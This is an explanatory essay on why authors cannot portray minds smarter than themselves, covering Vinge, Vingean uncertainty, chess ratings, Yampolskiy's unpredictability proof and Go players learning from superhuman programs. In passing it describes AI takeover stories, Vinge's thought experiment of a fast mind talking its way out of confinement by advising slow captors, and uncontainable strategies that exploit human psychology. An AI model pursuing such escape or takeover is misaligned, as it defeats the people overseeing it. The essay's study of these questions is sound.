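# The difficulty of depicting minds smarter than the author

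## What did Vinge say that writers cannot do?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He won five Hugo Awards, the field's top prize, and popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point past which machines or people of greater than human intelligence make the future unrecognisable. An early failure led him to observe that writers cannot fully portray a mind more intelligent than their own. They can say that a character is brilliant and show other characters' amazement, but supplying the brilliant thoughts is harder, because having them would take intelligence the writers lack.

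The difficulty is greatest with superintelligence, meaning a mind that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. Two kinds of story face this difficulty. In takeover stories, an AI system gains control of the world against human wishes. Many of these stories need a superintelligence to do it, and some authors offer theirs as forecasts. In rational fiction, characters solve problems by reasoning that the reader could in principle have done first. Sherlock Holmes can announce a conclusion and explain it afterwards, but a hero of rational fiction has to work from information already on the page, so the author cannot hide the reasoning.

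### The story that Campbell turned down

In 1962 Vinge was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. As Vinge, in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, tells it, he worked out a social background, with cheap fusion power and an economic depression, and assumed that scientists would try the device on chimpanzees before they tried it on his hero. He then described the whole plot to his younger sister. She thought it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the human one, which he considered the important one, until the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought it and ran it in March 1966. (It was the first story Vinge wrote that sold, though SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, dates his debut in print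 to another story, "Apartness", in June 1965.)

The hero of Vinge's *Bookworm, Run!* is Norman Simmons, a surgically altered chimpanzee with roughly human intelligence and, according to Wikipedia's article on the story, a wireless link in his brain. The link gives him access to the United States government's files, including secret ones, and he goes on the run because of what he has learned from them. Norman is superhuman only in how much he can look up. The young Vinge had asked himself what memory was if not the retrieval of information, and an author can fake retrieval. Vinge made up a few lines of a technical manual and had them run through Norman's head.

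Vinge also let Norman's gift go wrong. Norman calls up the wrong document at a bad moment and is nearly overwhelmed by cross-references. He takes off in a light aircraft with the flying instructions scrolling through his mind, climbs too steeply and stalls. Despite all the facts at his disposal, he has the judgement of a bright, frightened child, which is a character a high-school student can write. According to The Alexandrian, a website that reviewed all of Vinge's fiction, these limits on the hero and the device let Vinge avoid depicting a mind that nobody could understand.

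A human hero would not have had those limitations. Vinge never wrote that sequel, but he once tried something similar and sent it to Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces Vinge's account of this from his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*.

Vinge quotes only that opening, which leaves some doubt about what Campbell meant. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a personal web page from 2005, suggests that he may only have been telling a young contributor that he could not sell the story, at least not to Campbell. But Campbell had held the stronger view, that such a story cannot be written, for decades. Panshin's *Man Beyond Man*, a history of the period's science fiction, describes his response when A. E. van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel told from the viewpoint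 of a superior successor to mankind. Campbell later recalled objecting that "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint", unless you are a superman yourself.

Van Vogt wrote it anyway, with a hunted and ignorant boy as his superman, and *Slan* became the magazine's best-liked story of 1940. Campbell cheerfully admitted that the book had proved him wrong, but he conceded fairly little. He still maintained in a letter to another writer, Clifford Simak, that "the super-man can't be fully portrayed", because a superhuman child passes through stages at or below the adult human level, where a writer can handle him, and then moves out of reach. Campbell therefore had a worked-out position by the time Vinge's manuscript arrived, and the simplest reading of his reply to Vinge is that he meant what he wrote.

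According to Panshin, van Vogt differed from Campbell in treating superiority as relative. The received idea had been that a superman is unfathomable by definition, so a writer could portray only an ordinary human or a character no one can understand. Van Vogt's hero is somewhat more able than the people around him and keeps improving, with no single step at which he becomes unfathomable. If van Vogt was right, the writer's difficulty grows with the gap between author and character, and a writer might be able to portray someone a little cleverer than themselves.

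### An opaque wall

Vinge thought the rejection applied to much more than his one manuscript. He had extrapolated from a technology, as science fiction writers normally do, and the method had failed. In the 1987 passage he explained the failure by comparing Mark Twain, who was bright enough to have predicted television, with a dog, which never could have.

Twain doesn't know about television because he lacks a century of discoveries. But he knows about the telegraph and the theatre, and he has the kind of mind that can combine the two and imagine what might result. More information would improve his guess, but no amount would help the dog. Vinge feared that a human writer facing a greater intelligence is in the dog's position but believes he is in Twain's. He thought writers could at best "creep up on the Singularity, and hang ten at its edge". He advised them to keep such minds offstage,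 or to show them as children or in disguise.

Vinge was making the wider claim in print by January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni* that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry *Singularity*. He compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and wrote that it already haunted a number of science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. The idea became famous through his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay argued, with dates, that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that these would then drive further progress at their own pace. Vinge drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had imagined in the 1960s an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity.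 Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still.

Vinge suggested that writers of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to respect science, may have been the first to feel the impact of approaching superhuman intelligence, because they write specific stories about what technology may do. A novelist can't leave the future vague, since a novel needs particular characters who want particular things. More and more, Vinge wrote, these writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable within a lifetime or so. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed likely to arrive only after humans were no longer in charge.

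Vinge was one writer describing his colleagues, and he did not say how many of them felt as he did. His account fits his own career fairly well. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said that the grand far-future stories he loved conflicted with his belief that such futures would belong to beings unlike us. He added that in other people's hard science fiction, readers can often see the author add something to the background that keeps superhuman minds from arriving or constrains them, so that the story can still be about "human-size characters".

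### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes two meanings of "smarter than human." He reached the distinction through an argument about confinement. If you were locked in your house, with only limited contact with captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, he thought you could surely come up with advice, over years of your own time, that would incidentally set you free. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs much faster.

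Strong superhumanity means a mind better in kind than a human's, which no sped-up human mind could match. To illustrate the difference, Vinge returned to the example of a dog. He imagined its mind running at very high speed for centuries and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no. He allowed that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result, and this concession conveys much of his point that the dog's mind lacks the necessary structure, which extra time would not provide.

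This distinction largely determines what a writer can fake. A writer can spend far longer working out a fast character's thoughts than the character spends thinking them. *Vinge law* credits the novelist Larry Niven with the observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose or solve. On Vinge's figure of a million to one, a year of the author's work equals about half a minute of the character's time, so a patient writer can do the thinking behind half a minute of weak superhumanity. One day of the character's life, however, would hold some 2,700 years of thought, so a novelist can manage a scene this way but hardly a campaign. An author can fake Norman's borrowed files in a similar way, by visiting a library or inventing one.

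If Vinge's dog comparison holds, a writer could work for a thousand years without producing one authentic thought of a strongly superhuman mind. Towards the end of the essay, Vinge proposes that such minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far beyond speech or writing, that pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on. He is describing how the mind is built, and he gives no example of something it might think.

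It is debatable how much Vinge's dog comparison shows. Vinge conceded that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and claimed only that the difference "appears to be profound". The comparison also has an obvious weakness, because humans, unlike dogs, write things down, check them and build on what other people found. A thousand years of human living therefore produced a great deal that no one could have thought of at the start. The comparison makes it easy to imagine a mind as far beyond ours as ours are beyond dogs', but it doesn't establish that one is possible. Still, Vinge noticed that most speculation about superintelligence pictures only the fast kind, and at least one reason to expect this is that the fast kind is the one writers can depict.

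### The author's limit and the reader's

The rule that now carries Vinge's name is in someone else's words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist who helped to start the genre of rational fiction, rephrased the observation as Vinge's Law: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." The reason that *Vinge law* gives is that to really know how such a character would think, you would have to be that smart yourself. (A sister claim about forecasting, Vinge's Principle, holds that you cannot foresee exactly what a smarter agent will do, as with a chess program that beats you.)

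Yudkowsky's version is broader and more careful than Campbell's letter. It is broader because it applies even to human characters, such as a great physicist or a master strategist in an ordinary novel. It is more careful because the word "significantly" leaves room for a character somewhat cleverer than the author, much as van Vogt's view did. The entry also limits the rule to realistic characters, so an author can still simply say that a character is a genius.

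The law concerns what an author can think of, not what a reader can follow, though Vinge tended to treat the two as one. In the 1987 passage he writes both that extrapolation breaks down, which is a problem for the author, and that the world will pass beyond our understanding, which affects everyone. He told Blaschke that realistic stories of such futures are so hard to write because "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". His dog, which cannot predict television, illustrates the limit on what an author can think of. The goldfish he brought up in a 2008 interview with David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, illustrates the limit on what a reader can follow, since it could not understand the two men's conversation even while it was going on.

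People can often follow reasoning they could never have come up with. A student can check every line of a proof she could not have found in a lifetime, and a reader who failed to guess the murderer can easily follow the detective's explanation. It therefore matters whether a superintelligence exceeds only what an author can invent or also what readers can understand. A cleverer author, or one who works at it longer, can invent more, but what readers can understand stays the same whoever does the writing. If they could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning, even a perfectly accurate transcript of it would be useless as fiction, because they would see a character doing inexplicable things and then winning.

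Campbell's "neither can anyone else" is true of human writers whether the limit is the author's alone or also the reader's. If only the author is limited, people could read and enjoy the unwritten story if somebody were able to write it. If the reader is limited too, no such story exists for us. In both cases, when a human author has spelled out an AI's winning plan and a human reader has understood it, a human could have thought of that plan.

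## Why can't you predict a smarter mind, and what can you predict?

Vinge's Principle rests on the idea that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's every move would be as smart as the agent. The usual argument for this uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Chess suits the argument because everyone knows what the players want and the results show who is better. You can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but you can still predict with great confidence that it will beat you.

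### Playing Deep Blue's moves

This argument expands on a brief one in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. Suppose you could name the move Deep Blue would make in any chess position. You could then enter a tournament on your own and play those moves. Your games would be the same, move for move, as Deep Blue's games against those opponents, so you would win as often as it would. But you are a much weaker player than Deep Blue, so there must be positions in which you cannot name its move.

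Even the people who wrote the program couldn't predict the machine's moves, because they had made it play better than they did.

In principle, a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, calls this taking the "design stance" towards a chess computer, which means assuming that the machine works as its makers intended and following its instructions. But according to Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million possible moves per second. A person who evaluated one per second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of this, and over eleven hundred years to reproduce three minutes. So you can't predict Deep Blue's move within the time that a game allows. With a thousand years per move you could, but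 then you could also play as well as Deep Blue. On Kasparov's description, the machine's advantage is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

Predicting all of a player's moves would let you play as well as that player, but you can also play that well without being able to predict the moves. Two equal players often surprise each other, because many positions offer several good moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a study of neural networks that play chess, notes that when a position has several strong moves, it is misleading to score a network only on whether it picked the same move as Stockfish, the strongest chess program. The study therefore also counts a move as good if it is among Stockfish's top few.

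Even being much stronger than a chess player doesn't let you foresee that player's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often chess programs chose the move a human had played in the same position. It tested various versions of Stockfish and Leela, both superhuman programs, and none matched human players of any skill level more than 46% of the time. Maia did better. *Maia-2* (2024) describes it as a set of nine networks, each trained on the games of ordinary players of one strength. The 2020 study also found that tree search, the calculation of moves and replies that makes chess programs strong, made Maia worse at predicting people. So if you fail to predict an opponent, they may be smarter than you, equally smart, or a bad player whose mistakes you don't share.

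Researchers have come fairly close to running the Deep Blue argument as an experiment. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks that learned from Stockfish's judgements and then played without any search of their own. The researchers measured how often the networks picked Stockfish's move and how well they played. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the largest network, built by Google DeepMind, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which the paper describes as grandmaster strength. The network learned to estimate how good a position or move is, which is a slightly different task from copying Stockfish's move. An imitator can evidently play very well without predicting every move correctly, though it would have to predict every move to be exactly as good as the original by this method.

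### Knowing the outcome without the route

Deep Blue's programmers did know that it would try to win and would steer the game towards positions it ranked highly. Arbital calls this mixture of ignorance and knowledge "Vingean uncertainty". With a sufficiently intelligent program, you become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. This departs from Vinge, who described an opaque wall hiding the whole future beyond it.

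The idea goes back at least to Dennett's 1971 paper. He wrote that when a chess computer is too complicated to predict from its design, its opponent can still ask what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and what the machine knows about the position. Dennett called this the "Intentional stance", which means treating the machine as if it had beliefs and desires. He thought it was already the only practical way to predict the best chess computers of the time. Such a prediction can fail, he noted, if you don't know the machine's goals or information, if there is no single best move, or if you are "not so good as the computer" at finding it. The last of these is the core of Vinge's Principle, and Dennett described it twelve years before Vinge's column in *Omni*, though he treated it as one weakness among several.

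Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that the same method can often predict the broad outcome when it can't predict the details. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so a predictor who can't tell which of those a player will choose has still ruled out most of the options. Similarly, you may be very sure which side a politician will take in a speech without being able to predict the words.

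To illustrate this, Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian that can calculate the path of every particle. They watch Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after working out the whole journey, including how the driver brakes to avoid a collision at an intersection five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. The human doesn't need to know the route, because the driver will take whatever turns bring everyone home for dinner.

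In that example the human is predicting other humans. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to people more capable than the predictor. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an October 2008 post on Read the Sequences, he asked what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would predict that either man would make whichever move looked best to Yudkowsky himself, so he would give the same answer for both. His belief affects only his prediction of the result. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss or a draw would count against that prediction.

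In the post's other example, a friend drives a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict whether the friend will turn at each junction, but he confidently expects to arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house. To expect this, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan, and knows the city.

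### A forty-move game in figures

Chess players rate their strength with the Elo system, which lets us put numbers on both kinds of prediction. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Your expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_self) / 400))

where R_self is your rating and R_opponent is your opponent's. Equal players each expect half a point, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

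The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own rating at about 1,100 and gives Stockfish 14 an estimated 3549. The difference is 2,449 points. Dividing by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10 to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million. Someone with titotal's rating should therefore expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. (Against Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853, the formula gives about one point in 24,000 games.)

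These numbers are rough. As titotal notes, Elo estimates become crude when the rating gap is very large, and the real chance against Stockfish is probably lower still, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. Ratings from different pools of players are also hard to compare. *How Reasoning Evolves* gives Stockfish 3652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists in April 2026, which the formula converts to one point in 2.4 million games. The formula also assumes that both sides start with all their pieces, and titotal beat Stockfish easily when it started without its queen. But for an ordinary game, all of these estimates lead to the same forecast, that Stockfish will win, and that forecast will almost never be wrong.

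Suppose the spectator also has to name Stockfish's moves. If the game lasts 40 moves and the spectator has an independent 50% chance of naming each one, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.5^40, or about 9 in 10 trillion.

The 50% is only an assumption, but the 2020 study offers a rough substitute. If Stockfish picks the same move as a human in 46% of positions, then a human who guesses that Stockfish will make the move they would make is right in 46% of those positions. That figure was the best result for any program at any level of human skill, and the positions came from games between people, so the rate against Stockfish could well be different. The table shows how quickly the chance falls over a whole game.

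| Chance of naming one move | Chance of naming all 40 |
|---|---|
| 46% | about 3 in 100 trillion |
| 50% | about 9 in 10 trillion |
| 70% | about 6 in 10 million |
| 90% | about 1.5% |
| 99% | about 67% |

In a real game, some moves, such as obvious recaptures, are much easier to predict than others, so the table only gives a sense of scale. It still helps explain why a detailed takeover story is unlikely to be right. An author who narrates an AI's campaign step by step has to name each move. If the plot has 40 steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole sequence has only a 1.5% chance of happening. Someone who claims only that the AI would win doesn't have to get any of those steps right.

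But a tiny chance of predicting a whole sequence doesn't show that something intelligent produced it. The chance of predicting 40 coin tosses in a row is also 0.5^40, even though coin tosses involve no intelligence.

### RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how Deep Blue's unpredictability differs from a coin's. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. Even if you know hardly anything about chess, these probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves you give 10% happen about a tenth of the time. For example, if there are 20 legal moves, you can give each one 5%. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any position, your forecast is the same for both players, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

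RandomBlue is a worse player than you are. You would always play the best move you could find, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you thought Deep Blue would. Suppose that in every position you assign a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders to you. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of playing at least one such move (1 − 0.95^40), and most of these moves really will be blunders. Deep Blue sometimes plays such moves too, but only when its search has found a reason to.

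A surprising move should therefore lower your expectation of winning if Deep Blue makes it, and raise it if RandomBlue does. Suppose your opponent gives up its queen for no gain that you can see, and you had put the chance of this at 1%. Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates a higher chance of winning after that move than after any other legal move. So if Deep Blue gives up its queen, you learn that it rated the sacrifice above the move you had expected. The expected move may be worse than you thought, but Deep Blue also rated the sacrifice above every other move, most likely because the sacrifice is much better than you thought. You should now expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, you learn nothing about the merits of the move, because RandomBlue chose it by lottery. You still have good reason to think it was a blunder, and you can expect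 to win sooner.

Strictly speaking, these two sets of beliefs are inconsistent. If you assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's moves in every possible position, multiplying them out over every possible game would give you the same chance of winning against both. A perfect reasoner would notice this and change some of the forecasts. Nobody can do that calculation for chess, so we rely instead on knowing that Deep Blue is looking for ways to win and RandomBlue isn't. Arbital attributes this to our lack of "logical omniscience", the ability to see everything that follows from what we believe. Only limited reasoners can therefore have Vingean uncertainty.

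Yudkowsky had published an earlier version in "Expected Creative Surprises", the day before "Belief in Intelligence". That version used Kasparov instead of Deep Blue, and its random player drew its moves from Yudkowsky's own guesses. The post describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", which Yampolskiy (2019) quotes with approval in *Unpredictability of AI*.

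### A proof about superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents Vinge's Principle as a formal impossibility result about AI. He claims that we cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

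This is the Deep Blue argument with a superintelligence in place of a chess computer. The substitution makes the conclusion much more general but one step less secure. Chess skill consists of choosing moves, so someone who can name Deep Blue's move in every position has Deep Blue's skill. The link between prediction and skill is less clear for other kinds of competence. A nurse who has worked with a surgeon for twenty years may know which instrument the surgeon will want next without knowing much about surgery. She would fail in an operation unlike any she had seen, so she is no counterexample to the proof, which concerns someone who can predict *every* decision. But the proof is compatible with predictions like hers. It shows that a person will get some of a superintelligence's decisions wrong, but not how many or which. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts may do better than chance.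 A later title for the paper, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", describes his result more exactly. It appears in the references of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021).

Yampolskiy also proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between what an observer believes before and after seeing something. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He gives no data for this, and RandomBlue is a problem for it. You start with the same forecasts for RandomBlue's moves as for Deep Blue's, so a move you gave a 1% chance is equally surprising from either, but Deep Blue plays far better than you and RandomBlue plays worse. You can't learn anything about an agent's intelligence from a surprise unless you see whether it helped the agent.

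The paper concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof alone, because guaranteeing that a system is safe may not require foreseeing each of its actions. Deep Blue's makers could guarantee that it would never make an illegal move by checking each move against the rules before the machine played it, even though they didn't know which legal moves it would make. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who hope that we can predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, and "safe" is far harder to define than "legal in chess", so Yampolskiy may still be right that 100% safe AI is impossible.

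### Where the argument stops

Arbital allows an exception for extremely simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best way to play. The standard example is tic-tac-toe. Anyone who has learned the game properly can force a draw, so a superintelligence could not play it better than they do. You might not guess which corner it would choose, but you could list in advance every move that keeps the draw, and none of its moves could turn out to be better than you had judged.

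Most of what people care about is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe, but we often know enough of the rules to exclude some outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen, who thinks it ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world with a dominant AI and proposes starting with what the laws of physics forbid. Yampolskiy's paper also includes an example from Arbital about turning lead into gold. Chemists understand reactions well enough for us to believe that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't do this with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. We know much less about some other domains, above all human psychology, and Arbital's contributors cite our ignorance there as a reason to expect strong uncontainability (an agent's ability to use strategies we would not recognise as working even if we were shown them).

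An agent can also be unpredictable without being smart. RandomBlue is one example, and Yampolskiy takes a more realistic one from Arbital. An AI might find strategies nobody foresaw by searching options that people find hard to think about, yet be less competent than people overall. This matters in fiction because an author can easily make a character's behaviour baffling. If a superintelligence in a novel does something no one expected, the reader has no evidence of its intelligence until the action succeeds, and the author decides whether it does.

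An outcome can also be predictable without anything intelligent causing it. A reader's comment on *Meaning and Agency*, an essay that sketches a mathematical version of Dennett's stance, gives the example of a mountain, which you can be sure will wear down over time even if you know very little about the chemistry of erosion. The mountain isn't trying to do anything. The driver in the airport example, by contrast, will take another route if the road is closed, even if this means driving away from the airport for a while, whereas water doesn't flow uphill for a stretch to reach the sea sooner.

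The essay suggests that we perceive agency when something is better than us at a task. Another comment objects that children are clearly agents, although they do everything less competently than the adult who wrote it. The essay's author replies that children surprise him often enough, in pursuit of their own goals, to count as agents. Either way, you can use an agent's goals to predict it whether it is more or less capable than you, but when it is more capable, you have little else to base a prediction on.

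Not knowing the goals is therefore a serious problem. Yudkowsky could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov wanted to win, and the passenger expected to reach the airport because he knew his friend wanted to take him there. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend's skill and knowledge of the city would make the passenger more likely to miss it. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can predict only that a superintelligence with unknown goals will probably get what it wants.

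If a smarter agent's past actions have all led to the same sort of result, you can still guess that this result is its goal and expect more of it. Arbital also gives the example of finding a giant alien machine whose purpose we don't know. If it contained superconducting cables, we could infer that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes. This inference relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will often want the same means. Nick Bostrom, in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that we might even predict the world after the singularity in some detail. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences and so should be able to influence their values, which will then determine what the world looks like. This depends on people successfully giving a machine the values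 they intend. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases we may know a system's overall goal only vaguely, as with "make the world better".

To predict that an agent will achieve its goal, you also need reason to think that it can. In chess, the ratings of Kasparov and Stockfish summarise many games against opponents whose strength we also know, and we are confident that Stockfish will win almost entirely because of that record. There is no such record for takeovers, because no superintelligence has yet tried to take over the world. Someone who predicts that one would succeed has to argue from what they think intelligence can achieve in the world, and against how much opposition.

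## Can people follow superhuman thinking once it is shown to them?

Vinge's Principle says that you can't predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, such as Deep Blue's next move. But once Deep Blue has played the move, you can study it for as long as you like, and you may well come to see why it was good. If people can usually do this, a novelist could get around the limit Vinge described by taking a superior mind's thoughts from elsewhere, perhaps from a chess program or some future machine, and printing them. Readers would then follow reasoning that neither they nor the writer could have produced.

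### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

When someone shows you an answer you could not have found, you may see at once that it works, as with the solution to a riddle you couldn't solve. You may need to learn some new facts first. Or you may never understand it, however long anyone spends explaining it.

People may need new facts to understand a solution they are shown. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. If you suggested running cold river water over surfaces near the house, they would understand why it made sense. But they wouldn't recognise an air conditioner as a solution from a sketch or even an exact blueprint, because they don't know the facts it relies on, such as how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Arbital describes our century as "strongly uncontainable"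 for the eleventh in this sense.

A medieval householder could learn enough physics in a few years to understand an air conditioner, but no course of lessons will teach a chimpanzee about pressure and temperature, even though it can enjoy the cool air. Both cases fit the definition of strong uncontainability, which depends only on whether we would recognise the strategy in advance. The difference matters a great deal to a novelist, because a novel can include a physics lesson, but nothing an author writes will help a reader who is in the chimpanzee's position.

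People who expect a superintelligence to be strongly uncontainable argue partly from history. Medieval people had the same kind of brain as we do, yet they could not have verified most of the best modern solutions to their problems. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Proponents also cite our ignorance of human psychology, since many of the ways people have found to exploit it were surprising.

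Sceptics reply that we understand other fields well, such as the chemistry that rules out turning lead into gold. They also argue that if physics allowed faster-than-light travel, it would be even harder to explain why no older alien civilisation has reached us. This is weak evidence that even the most capable agents possible have limits, but it mainly concerns interstellar travel and has little bearing on what a machine might do in one city.

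The argument from history is good, but it supports only the claim that we would need new facts. Medieval people could have learned how an air conditioner works because their brains were like ours. Humans would be in the chimpanzee's position only if they faced a mind that was better in kind, which Vinge called strong superhumanity, and history has no example of that.

### Deutsch's claim that nothing is beyond us

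The physicist David Deutsch denies that another mind could understand something humans are unable to understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he discusses the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. To the objection that some computations may be beyond our brains in principle, he answers that brains and computers are already universal, meaning that each can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He considers the belief that we would still be unable to understand something another mind does, for reasons no machine could remedy, equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

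On Deutsch's view, humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and there is no higher one. Any superhumanity would be weak superhumanity, meaning that a superior mind could be faster than ours and remember more, but could not have an idea that we would be unable to learn.

The best reply is that universality concerns computing, and you can compute something without understanding it. With enough paper and time, you could carry out by hand every operation that a superhuman mind performs while it grasps an idea, and you might still not understand the idea. Deutsch would say that understanding means having a good explanation, which lets you skip most of those steps. But his claim then requires that everything a superior mind understands has an explanation short enough for a human to take in, and the universality of computers doesn't guarantee that.

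Chess endgames may be a case where people can't follow superhuman thinking even when they are shown it. Computers have worked out perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces on the board, and some of the wins last hundreds of moves in which strong players can see no plan. Anyone can check that the moves win, but nobody has found an explanation of them that is much shorter than the moves themselves.

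No experiment can refute Deutsch, because a failure to teach people something shows only that this attempt failed, and he can always answer that nobody has found the right explanation yet. But this dispute matters less to novelists than to philosophers, because a reader gives a novel perhaps ten hours and can't use an explanation that takes a thousand years to absorb. The practical question is how much of a superior player's or prover's thinking people can follow in a reasonable time, and researchers have some evidence about that.

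### Learning from Go programs

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, played a match against the world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, became famous. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make that move. Cade Metz, who covered the match for *Wired*, reported that one of the commentators thought it was a mistake and that Lee took about 15 minutes to answer it. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, told Metz that he had never seen a human play such a move and called it beautiful.

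Professionals would almost never have thought of AlphaGo's move 37, but they could appreciate it with the knowledge they already had. Not all of them did so immediately, and it helped that they knew AlphaGo had won the first game and could watch how the second developed. If an unknown amateur had played the same move, many of them might have dismissed it.

Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, which quotes him, adds that a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 89–11 a few months later. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself. If Ke Jie was right, professionals had a lot to learn, and other researchers have tried to measure how much they learned.

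Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program would have made. This required generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

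*Computers and chess masters* cites a separate study by Choi and colleagues that measured the change. The quality of Go players' decisions had stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of AlphaGo's type came out. Decision quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

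These players could have improved by copying the machine without following its reasons. *Hybrid social learning* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, which is what copying would produce. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises Shin's contrary view that the programs have improved how people reason and made them more inventive. The rise in new moves is some evidence for this, but not very strong, since a move memorised from a program also counts as new the first time a professional plays it. To separate understanding from memory, researchers have to test people on positions they haven't seen.

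### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human examples. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that were both useful and new to humans. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes the plans AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected, and selected chess positions to illustrate it.

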